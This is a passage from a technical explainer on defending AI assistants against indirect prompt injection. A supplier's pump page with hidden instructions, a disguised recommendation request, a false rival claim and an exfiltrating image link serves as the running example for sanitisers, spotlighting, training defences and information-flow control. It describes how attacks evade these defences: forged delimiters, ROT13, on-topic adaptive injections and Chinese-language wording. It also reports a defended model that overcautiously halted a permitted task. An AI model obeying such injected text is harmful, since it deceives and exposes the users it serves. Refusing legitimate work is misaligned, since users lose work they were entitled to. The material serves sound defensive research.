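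Geng and colleagues suggest using the sanitiser to locate instructions and leaving the decision to a person or a separate rule. This would suit (d), which is meant for the buyer, not the assistant. The application could remove the sentence from the prompt and display it beside the answer as a quotation from the supplier, so the buyer still gets the ordering address.

### Selecting what is relevant to the question

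The method in *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the parts of the retrieved text that best match the user's question, on the assumption that an injected instruction will be off topic. It doesn't look for attacks.

1. Split the text at sentence boundaries into spans of at least 50 characters.
2. Use an embedding model to turn the question and each span into a list of numbers, or vector.
3. Give all the spans equal weights that add up to 1.
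4. Adjust the weights in 20 small steps to increase the score MI − 0.4 × Var.
5. Keep the spans with the highest weights, 5 for a short text or 40 for a long one.
6. Put the most relevant span first and tell the model to answer only from these spans.

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Phan and colleagues approximate it as −½ ln(1 − sim²), where sim is the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the weighted average of the spans' vectors. A similarity of 0.3 gives an MI of about 0.05 and 0.8 gives about 0.51, so relevant text scores much higher. Var measures how widely the spans are scattered around their average. Subtracting it penalises a span that has little in common with the others.

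Removing the penalty raised the success rate of attacks on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.5% to 12%.

Phan and colleagues tested three models on short encyclopedia passages containing five types of attack. The average attack success rate was between 70% and 87% without a defence and about 0.5% with MINE. On texts of about 4,000 words, the rate with MINE was between 0.4% and 1.6%. Selection barely lowered accuracy on clean passages. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 92.2% of questions correctly with MINE and 92.5% without it.

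A filter can also achieve a low ASR by deleting too much. In the same tests, a trained filter called INDIRECT-PIA reduced the ASR to zero. But when the attack changed the topic gradually before giving its instruction, the large Llama answered only 4% of questions correctly after this filtering, compared with 92% after MINE. Tests of sanitisers should therefore report correct answers as well as failed attacks.

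### The supplier's page under both methods

Suppose the buyer first asks which supplier to choose for a pump that moves 40 cubic metres an hour, and later asks how to place an order. The table shows what the two algorithms would probably do with the visible request in (b) and the ordering instruction in (d), based on their designs rather than on tests.

| Item | PISanitizer, either question | MINE, choosing a supplier | MINE, placing an order |
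|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Request to recommend the supplier | Deleted, unless its polite wording attracts little attention | Kept, perhaps in first place | Possibly dropped |
| (d) Instruction to email an order form | Probably deleted | Probably dropped | Kept |

PISanitizer does not use the buyer's question. If (b) receives the most attention, the first round deletes it, and (d) is then the strongest instruction left for the second round. But (d), a direct request to email a form, may attract more attention than (b), a note saying that assistants list this supplier as preferred, so the sanitiser could wrongly delete (d) and leave (b). The specifications and (c) remain in either case. Geng and colleagues state that their method can't stop a false claim that contains no instruction.

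MINE handles (d) better because it keeps the instruction when the buyer needs it. However, (b) mentions pumps, suppliers and which one to prefer, just as the buyer's question does, so its vector is likely to be close to the question's. Its vector is also close to those of the other spans about pumps, so the penalty for scattered text doesn't remove (b). MINE doesn't measure whether a sentence gives an order. It may even help the attacker, because it puts the most relevant span at the top of the evidence.

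Phan and colleagues tested this weakness with an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings. The attacker wrote injections on the same topic as the document and placed them at both ends. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 4.8% of these attacks succeeded on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, compared with 90% and 99% without a defence. The rate may be higher on long texts partly because MINE keeps 40 spans there, which leaves more room for an injection. The share of correct answers on long texts also fell to 65%.

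The supplier doesn't need to know the algorithm to write something similar, because any request to recommend its pumps is already on topic. For the same reason, relevance selection won't remove the false claim about the rival's pump.

An operator could apply both methods, selecting the relevant spans first and then removing instructions from them. To survive both steps, an injection would have to be on topic and attract little attention, and (b) might meet both conditions. The second step could also remove (d) again when the buyer asks how to order.

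Product pages are also a problem for MINE, which Phan and colleagues designed for ordinary prose. They warn that structured data such as tables can produce spans too large to separate an injection from the legitimate content around it. If the supplier puts (b) in a row of the specification table, the request and the flow rate may end up in the same span, and MINE will keep or drop them together.

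## Marking retrieved text so the model treats it as data

Marking keeps the whole passage in the prompt and shows the model which words came from outside. The operator adds a signal to the retrieved text and explains it in the instructions, usually saying that the model may use the marked text as information but must not obey it. On the supplier's page, marking is meant to stop the model from following (a) and (b) while keeping (d) readable, so the assistant can still tell the buyer how to order. It does nothing about the false claim in (c), and the display program still has to block the image in (e).

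An operator can mark retrieved text whichever model they use, because marking only requires changing the prompt. A model's developer can also train the model to treat marked text differently.

### Spotlighting

Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed three forms of the prompt-only method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (March 2024), shown here on a harmless sentence.

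| Form | What the model receives | What the instructions explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | `The pump weighs 40 kg.` | – |
| Delimiters | `<<The pump weighs 40 kg.>>` | The document is between these symbols |
| Datamarking | `The^pump^weighs^40^kg.` | The document has this symbol between its words |
| Encoding | `VGhlIHB1bXAgd2VpZ2hzIDQwIGtnLg==` | The document is in base64 |

Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with 64 common characters, and larger models can read it without a separate decoding program. Datamarking and encoding change the whole text, so even a sentence in the middle of a long document is marked as data, whereas delimiters mark only the two ends.

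Hines and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack telling the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a summary that merely mentioned the keyword was a failed attack.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the attack success rate roughly in half, from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and to 8.0% when it answered questions about them, which is closer to what a RAG system does. Encoding had the lowest rates, 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2022 and 2023 and the attack was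 much cruder than a polite request to favour a supplier.

Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding reduced them sharply because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and only after testing it on the operator's own task.

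The benchmarks consisted of ordinary prose. Datamarking could do more damage to a pump's specification table, because its basic form replaces all whitespace, including the line breaks and tabs that separate rows and columns. An operator could keep those and mark only the spaces between words.

### Forged markers

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters in practice. An attacker who learns which symbols the system uses can include the closing symbol in a document and make the text after it look like the operator's instructions.

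Datamarking with a fixed symbol also leaves an attack unmarked if it is written without spaces, because the method works by replacing whitespace. The researchers suggest choosing a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random points between tokens. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing it, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

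Hines and colleagues recommend encoding retrieved text in base64 rather than ROT13. ROT13 shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker can therefore write an instruction in ROT13, which the system makes readable when it encodes the document.

They also suggest using a marker from Unicode's private-use characters, which ordinary documents shouldn't contain, and deleting any copies of it from the document before marking the text. In a RAG system, the sanitiser can delete these copies, but it must run before the marking step or it may delete the real markers too.

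### Why marking worked on Gemini

Hines and colleagues designed spotlighting to give the model a continuous signal of where text came from, but they acknowledged that they didn't clearly understand why it helped. Google DeepMind researchers offered a less favorable explanation in May 2025.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests Gemini as an assistant with access to email and calendars. The researchers used three automated methods to write attacks that tried to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens to an instruction, while Actor Critic and TAP write natural language. As a defense, the researchers inserted a special token after every eight characters of the untrusted text and added a warning to the system instructions.

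| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, unmarked → marked | Gemini 1.5 Pro, unmarked → marked | Gemini 2.0 Flash, unmarked → marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 84.4% → 0% | 99.4% → 3.4% | 98.6% → 13.0% |
| Actor Critic | 97.6% → 3% | 98.2% → 33.4% | 96.8% → 18.0% |
| TAP | 82.4% → 0% | 87.8% → 8.6% | 100% → 75.2% |

The attackers had not adapted any of these attacks to the marking, and attacks tuned against it did considerably better on Gemini 2.0.

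After varying the settings, Shi and colleagues concluded that marking worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. A marker inside a word splits what the model normally reads as one token into several. The model could still summarise the email, but it was less likely to follow the broken-up instruction. Ghadamyari and Habibi's zero-width attacks failed for a similar reason until the sanitiser removed the invisible characters.

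Results with paraphrasing fit this explanation. Having another model reword the email adds no label, yet it reduced the success rate of Beam Search and Actor Critic on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 1% or less. TAP still succeeded 40% of the time. Much of the protection against the other two attacks may therefore come from changing their exact wording.

If so, marking should work less well in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can mean as much as a word. A marker after every eight characters could leave a complete instruction intact, and datamarking that replaces spaces would leave most Chinese sentences unmarked. Shi and colleagues predicted this weakness but did not measure it. They translated TAP's attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and tested them on an undefended Gemini 2.0. About 74% became less effective, but some of the weaker attacks became more effective,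 most of all in Chinese. The supplier could write (b) in Chinese even if every buyer uses English, because the buyers' assistants can usually read Chinese.

The explanation also suggests that marking protects best against attacks that depend on an exact string of tokens, which a plainly worded request does not. TAP's high success rate on Gemini 2.0 is consistent with this, although Actor Critic also writes natural language and did much worse. More capable models may also read marked text more easily, including the injected instruction as well as the facts. The increase from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 hints at this, but the tests used email for one generation and calendar events for the other.

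Marking at this density roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues considered the increase minor because their emails were short, and marking added 100 to 200 tokens to a typical prompt. Marking five 500-word passages could add more than 3,000 tokens.

Marking also increased how often Gemini 1.5 Flash returned an empty response, from 8% to 68% of the Actor Critic prompts and from 6% to 44% of the TAP prompts. Empty responses to harmless emails did not increase significantly. An empty response protects the passport number, but it also helps an attacker who only wants to block an answer.

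### Where to put the explanation

The position of the warning can matter as much as its wording. When Shi and colleagues put a description of prompt injection in Gemini 1.5 Flash's system instructions, before the retrieved email, the success rate of the Actor Critic attack fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. It fell to 63.4% when they put the description after the email, and to 19.8% when they also added one example there. But placing this material at the end also reduced the quality score for summaries of harmless emails from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

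For the purchasing assistant, this suggests repeating the warning after the supplier's page and checking how this affects ordinary answers. The effect of any prompt-only method also depends on the model. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on three recent open models with the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 5.8% to 0.9% on Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on Nemotron (11.7% to 11.4%), and rose from 39.5% to 43.9% on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

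### Training the model to separate instructions from data

Early telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, so people who imitated the tones could make free calls. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate network. Hines and colleagues point out that current language models have no straightforward equivalent. Training can only approximate a separate channel.

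*StruQ* (2024) uses structured queries, in which ordinary code, called the front end, puts the operator's instructions and the retrieved data in separate parts of a fixed format. The developer starts with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and trains it on these queries, some with attacks in the data part, so that it learns to follow only the instruction part. The resulting models were secure against a wide range of attacks written by people and more resistant to automatically optimised ones, with little loss of quality. But both parts still enter the model as one sequence, so the separation depends on how well the model has learned it.

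SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to prompts that contain an attack. In each pair, the preferred response carries out the user's request, and the rejected one follows the injected instruction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In the newer version, SecAlign++, the original model writes the preferred response from a copy of the prompt without the attack.

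Dhouib and colleagues found that this training can make a model too cautious. In one example, a user asked for a password change, which required the assistant to retrieve a verification code with its tools and enter it. The original model completed the task, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish without help. Training had repeatedly penalised it for following directions in tool output and seldom rewarded it for following legitimate ones. A purchasing assistant with the same problem might refuse to use (d) when the buyer asks it to prepare an order.

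RAISED, their alternative, is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself:

1. The frozen copy invents small tasks with working tools. Many of them can be completed only by following legitimate guidance in a tool's output.
2. It solves each task, and software checks the result.
3. In a separate call, it plays the attacker. It sees a tool's output but not the user's request, writes an injected instruction and chooses where to insert it.
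4. The trainable copy reads either the clean or the attacked version and learns to predict the same next tokens that the frozen copy predicted on the clean one.

The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) ln(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

Here *q*(*v*) is the frozen copy's probability for the next token *v* on the clean text, and *p*(*v*) is the trainable copy's probability on whichever version it is reading. Suppose the next token decides between two pump suppliers, and the frozen copy gives them 70% and 30% on the clean page. If an injected instruction shifts the trainable copy to 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.58. If training brings it back to 69% and 31%, the divergence is almost zero. The trainable copy is rewarded for giving the supplier favoured by the injection the same probability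 as before the attack, not for avoiding it.

The table shows the results for Gemma on AgentDojo.

| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 55.8% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

The difference between the two trained defences was larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose documents may contain legitimate instructions as well as attacks. Without an attack, the undefended model completed 61.7% of tasks, the SecAlign++ model 45.6% and the RAISED model 60.0%. For the Nemotron model, doubling SecAlign++ training reduced AgentDojo ASR from 4.0% to 0.7% but also cut the score on one programming benchmark from 64.6 to 13.4. Low ASR alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a trained model.

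The choice of training tasks explains part of RAISED's advantage. When Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the frozen copy towards tasks with legitimate guidance, the share of AgentDojo tasks Gemma completed fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. A model evidently needs practice with sentences like (d) as well as (b).

The evidence that RAISED works covers only fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an attack that adapts to the model, but it mostly received no signal it could use to improve, and they don't count its failure as evidence of robustness. They tested no model larger than 30 billion parameters. On Qwen, spotlighting required no training and matched RAISED's 0.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo, so an operator whose model already resists most attacks may gain little from retraining it.

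### Instruction hierarchies

Developers of commercial models also train them to rank instructions by source. In an instruction hierarchy, the operator's system message usually outranks the user's message, which outranks the output of tools, including search results. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Shi and colleagues credit this approach to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who reported better resistance to attacks with minimal loss on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues describe spotlighting as a version of the approach that relies only on the prompt.

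The hierarchy can help only if retrieved passages are in the right part of the model's input. Many RAG systems paste the supplier's page into the user's message or even the system message, where it may get a higher rank than the supplier should have. If the model's interface has a separate slot for tool results, retrieved passages should go there.

Even then, a ranking doesn't settle every case. An order to abandon the buyer's question conflicts with the buyer's request, but (b) doesn't, because the buyer asked for a recommendation and (b) offers one.

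Google used a related kind of training for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues collected thousands of successful attacks, generated responses that carried out the user's request instead, and trained the model on the pairs. On a collection of attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers warn that this figure alone overstates the improvement, because new attacks written against Gemini 2.5 worked much more often than the old ones.

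### Reported resistance of current models

The security company Gray Swan runs a test that can be used to compare developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Claude Opus 4.8.

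| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 tries would succeed in about 38% of cases. The actual figure was 20.0%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is much weaker against others. A supplier who finds an attack that works can leave it on the page for every buyer's assistant to read.

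Rankings can change with the test. OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, reversed Gray Swan's order. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna had the lowest ASR, at 2.94%, and Sol had the highest, at 3.77%. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. One would expect this gap if the hierarchy protected operators from users better than it protects users from documents, but the gap doesn't prove that, because the two sets of attacks were different.

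Attack success also depends on the application around the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts of an attack in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. For browser agents using Opus 4.8 with thinking on, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A company that calls the same model from its own RAG pipeline may not get the protections included in that software.

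OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that new training has made the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the model's rules, so the claim doesn't show how Astra handles a supplier's page.

Most of these tests also measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something plainly unwanted, such as sending private data. A model can do very well on them and still favour a supplier whose page contains a request for a recommendation. Howard's two assistants likewise refused the strange hidden requests but solved the hidden algebra question.

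### What "untrusted" doesn't say about facts

Even if the marking stops the model from following any instruction on the supplier's page, the model can still repeat (c), because (c) is a claim that contains no instruction.

A broader warning not to believe untrusted text would also apply to the pump's weight, its flow rate and the ordering address, because they all carry the same label, and the assistant needs all of them. If it distrusts the whole page, it can't answer the buyer's question, but if it uses the page normally, it can use (c) as readily as the rest.

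Training does not remove the difficulty. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to carry out the user's request using the data it is given, even if that data is false. RAISED trains a model to reproduce what the original model would have done with the clean text, so, as Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge, the trained model keeps the original's errors. If the original model would have accepted (c) as true, the trained model will too.

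A model that treats retrieved text purely as data may also repeat item (b) as a fact. The statement that purchasing assistants list this supplier as preferred is a disguised request, but the model may report that the supplier has preferred status. The buyer then gets the answer the supplier wanted, even though the model didn't obey an instruction.

A more useful label would name the author, because a statement's reliability depends on who wrote it and what it is about.

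| Statement on the supplier's page | Is the supplier a good source for it? |
|---|---|
| Our pump weighs 40 kg | Usually |
| Send order forms to this address | Yes, if the page really is the supplier's |
| A rival has withdrawn its pump | No, the supplier gains if buyers believe it |
| Assistants list us as preferred | No, the buyer's company decides that |

If the prompt includes the author's name, the assistant can at least write "according to the supplier" before the claim about the rival. That warns the buyer that an interested party made the claim. To check the claim, the assistant would need another source, such as the rival's own product page.

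## Trust labels enforced by code outside the model

Marking only works if the model responds to the marks as intended. Information-flow control (IFC) instead uses ordinary code outside the model to label every text, work out the labels of anything the model writes from those texts, and check the labels before the assistant sends a message or places an order.

IFC leaves the supplier's page intact. It prevents the requests in (a) and (b) from triggering an order or an email without approval, and it can stop the image link in (e) from leaking confidential data. The ordering instruction in (d) remains usable, though the buyer may have to approve it first. IFC does not stop the false claim in (c), and the requests in (a) and (b) can still sway a recommendation.

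### Two labels and a rule for combining them

An integrity label records whether the system can trust a text, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The first labels come from the provenance records and access rights stored at ingestion. Everything the model writes then needs labels of its own, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take the rule for these from 1970s computer security. If the model writes *y* from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

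ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ)

Here ℓ is a text's label, and the join, ⊔, combines labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Joining "trusted" and "untrusted" gives "untrusted". If each confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers, the join keeps only the readers on every list.

Suppose the buyer asks which pump to order, and the assistant retrieves three documents:

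| Text | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's question | Trusted | All employees |
| Purchasing manual | Trusted | All employees |
| Contract prices | Trusted | The buyer and the finance team |
| Supplier's page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| **Answer** | **Untrusted** | **The buyer and the finance team** |

A single untrusted page makes the whole answer untrusted, and an order drafted from the answer inherits that label.

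Costa and colleagues describe two policies that code can check before the assistant acts. The first allows an action with consequences only if every text that influenced it is trusted, so the order has to wait for the buyer's approval. The second allows the assistant to send data only to people who are allowed to read it, so it can't email the answer to the supplier. If the operator treats loading an image as sending data, the second policy also covers (e), because the outside server is not a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues also blocked outgoing messages that contained an untrusted link.

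### Why almost everything becomes untrusted

Any part of a prompt can affect a language model's output, so the rule cautiously labels an answer untrusted if any passage in the prompt is untrusted. If a fifth of the passages in the corpus are untrusted and each answer uses ten chosen at random, about 89% of answers will be labeled untrusted (1 − 0.8^10). In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so one untrusted supplier page at the start causes every later answer to be labeled untrusted too.

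This is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Long before that, the purchasing assistant would ask buyers to approve nearly every order, and they might start approving orders without reading them.

### Counting only the passages that mattered

Often the supplier's page is in the prompt but the answer doesn't need it. If the buyer asks what pressure the company's pipes can withstand, the manual alone may be enough. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a method that drops the labels of passages like this:

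1. Answer the question from all the retrieved passages.
2. Choose a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and set aside every passage that doesn't qualify for it.
3. Calculate how probable the model finds the first answer when it has only the remaining passages.
4. If the answer is almost as probable as before, write a new answer from the remaining passages and give it the less restrictive label. Otherwise, keep the first answer and its label.

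If there are more than two possible labels, the method searches for the least restrictive ones that pass the test in step 3.

The test uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to the model. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). The new label passes if removing the passages raises perplexity by no more than a tolerance, λ.

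Siddiqui and colleagues set the tolerance, λ, to 0.2 in one experiment. Suppose the model gives each token of the pressure answer a probability of 0.80 with the supplier's page and 0.75 without it. Removing the page raises perplexity from 1.25 to 1.33, which is within the tolerance, so the assistant answers again from the manual and labels the new answer trusted. If the question is about the pump's flow rate, which only the supplier's page gives, the probability might drop to 0.30 without the page. Perplexity would rise to 3.33, and the answer would stay untrusted.

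The tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In a synthetic test with 14 documents per question (about 16,000 possible labels), the method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of questions. Asking the larger model which documents it had used gave the right set for 13%. In a test with pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, 647 of 3,465 questions could have had a better label than the cautious rule gives. The method found it for 57% of those questions with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 20 conversations with a tool-using assistant where a better label was possible, the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

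The method keeps the main guarantee of IFC because the model writes the new answer without seeing the excluded passages. Their text can't affect the answer, even if an attacker has fooled the test in step 3. Skipping the rewrite to save time would lose this guarantee. On the news articles, 23% of the smaller model's improved labels left out a source that the answer needed.

With this method, the buyer may not receive the same answer that the full set of passages would have produced. The method also may not find the least restrictive label, because extra documents sometimes make the model's answers worse. Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by adding distracting text that keeps the label untrusted.

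If the operator knows in advance that a task needs a trusted answer, it is simpler to retrieve only trusted documents. The purchasing assistant could research pumps on the open web but draft orders using only the manual and the company's supplier database.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Other designs avoid label creep by hiding untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. They build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

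CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns the user's request into a program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that a privileged model writes every step of the task in Python without seeing any retrieved text. Separate software runs the code, tracks which data each value came from, and checks the security policies before every tool call.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to find the ordering address on the supplier's page and send an order form there. The program might have three steps:

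1. Fetch the supplier's page and store it as `page`.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the ordering address from `page` and store it as `address`.
3. Email the order form to `address`.

The hidden sentence in (a) and the visible request in (b) reach only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows them, the program still sends one email and does nothing else. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step to the program.

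However, it can change the values the program uses. If an attacker replaces the ordering address on the page, the order form goes to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message body. The address in (d) then needs the buyer's approval, unless the program can take it from the supplier database.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time. It replaces untrusted text with a variable, such as `#page`, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading its contents. The planner can also read the variable's contents, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the code blocks later actions that require trusted input. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose program must be complete before any data arrives.

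FIDES can also limit how much information from untrusted text reaches the planner. It can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and force the output to be yes or no. The label records that the result is untrusted but limited to those two values. A policy can accept the result for some actions, since a single bit can't hold an instruction.

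Neither labels nor variables prevent every leak. FIDES tracks data that the assistant copies from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant opens a supplier's page of expensive pumps only when the budget is above a certain amount, the supplier can learn something about the budget from its web server's log.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

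Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The table shows the number of successful attacks with GPT-4o, excluding results the researchers considered misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four areas.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
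|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The labels and policy checks stopped the attacks even in an ordinary agent, but the agent then completed only half as many tasks. Hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss. The recovery was larger with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, than with GPT-4o because o1 used the variables better.

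Many of the remaining failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as pay a bill. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the code blocks the payment. Item (d) would cause the same problem if the buyer told the assistant to follow the supplier's ordering instructions.

The zeros also depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator doesn't know where attacks will appear. A shared drive wrongly labelled trusted, for example, would let outside partners' instructions through.

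Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise CaMeL's AgentDojo results as much better security than spotlighting, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower to run than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because the model has to write a whole program.

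### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to IFC. They compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that acts without asking. Many companies wouldn't allow the unprotected agent to do that, and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot already ask before taking actions with consequences. The researchers therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without needing any approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

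| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels violate a policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, tells the planner which labels and policies apply, so the planner can avoid opening a variable if that would block a later step. With o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed a similar share of tasks. The count assumes that people approve every legitimate request and refuse every attack, so it doesn't measure mistakes by tired users.

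PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

Endorsing the supplier's page would be risky because it would also make the hidden sentence in (a) trusted. The approval screen should therefore show the exact text the planner will receive. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work.

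### Summaries inherit the label

A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted too, however neutral it sounds, because the page's author can influence what it contains. The untrusted label is easy to lose when one program passes the summary to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three AI agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. As a result, the messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

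Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly with the strongest models.

Storing a summary can have the same effect over a longer period. Suppose the assistant saves its notes on suppliers to the company wiki, and one note says this supplier has preferred status. The note contains no instruction for a detector to find, and its recorded author is the company's own assistant. When another buyer's question retrieves the note a month later, a rule that labels all wiki content as reliable internal information will label the note that way too. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in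 assistants that keep memory between tasks.

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attacker sent planted text through a tool the system trusted. The attack success rate was 100% when the stored text took on the tool's trust level and 0% when it kept the level of its original source. The researchers did not build the software needed to track sources through every tool, which they consider the difficult part.

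Several 2026 designs attempt this tracking. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, so MemLineage stores the label with the saved text. In *PerMIT* (2026), a summary of untrusted text can become trusted only if the software displays it to the user and the user confirms it. The software then makes a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. PerMIT also treats text the user pastes, but not text the user types, as untrusted. This would help if a buyer copied part of the supplier's page into a question.

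Repetition shouldn't raise a text's trust level. The design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) counts only confirmations from independent trusted sources, so a supplier can't make a claim more trusted by repeating it on ten pages.

Inherited labels can also block useful information. If the supplier's page warns of a fault in its own pump, the assistant's note about the warning inherits the page's untrusted label, even though the supplier is probably the best source on the fault.

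### Blocking an action doesn't correct an answer

IFC can block an action or a disclosure, but it can't make a text answer correct. The zeros for FIDES exclude attacks that only change what the assistant writes. For example, one AgentDojo attack is an instruction to recommend a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues did not count it as a real injection because it neither changed the agent's actions nor disclosed confidential data. Item (b) is the same kind of attack, so the assistant could recommend the supplier without violating any policy.

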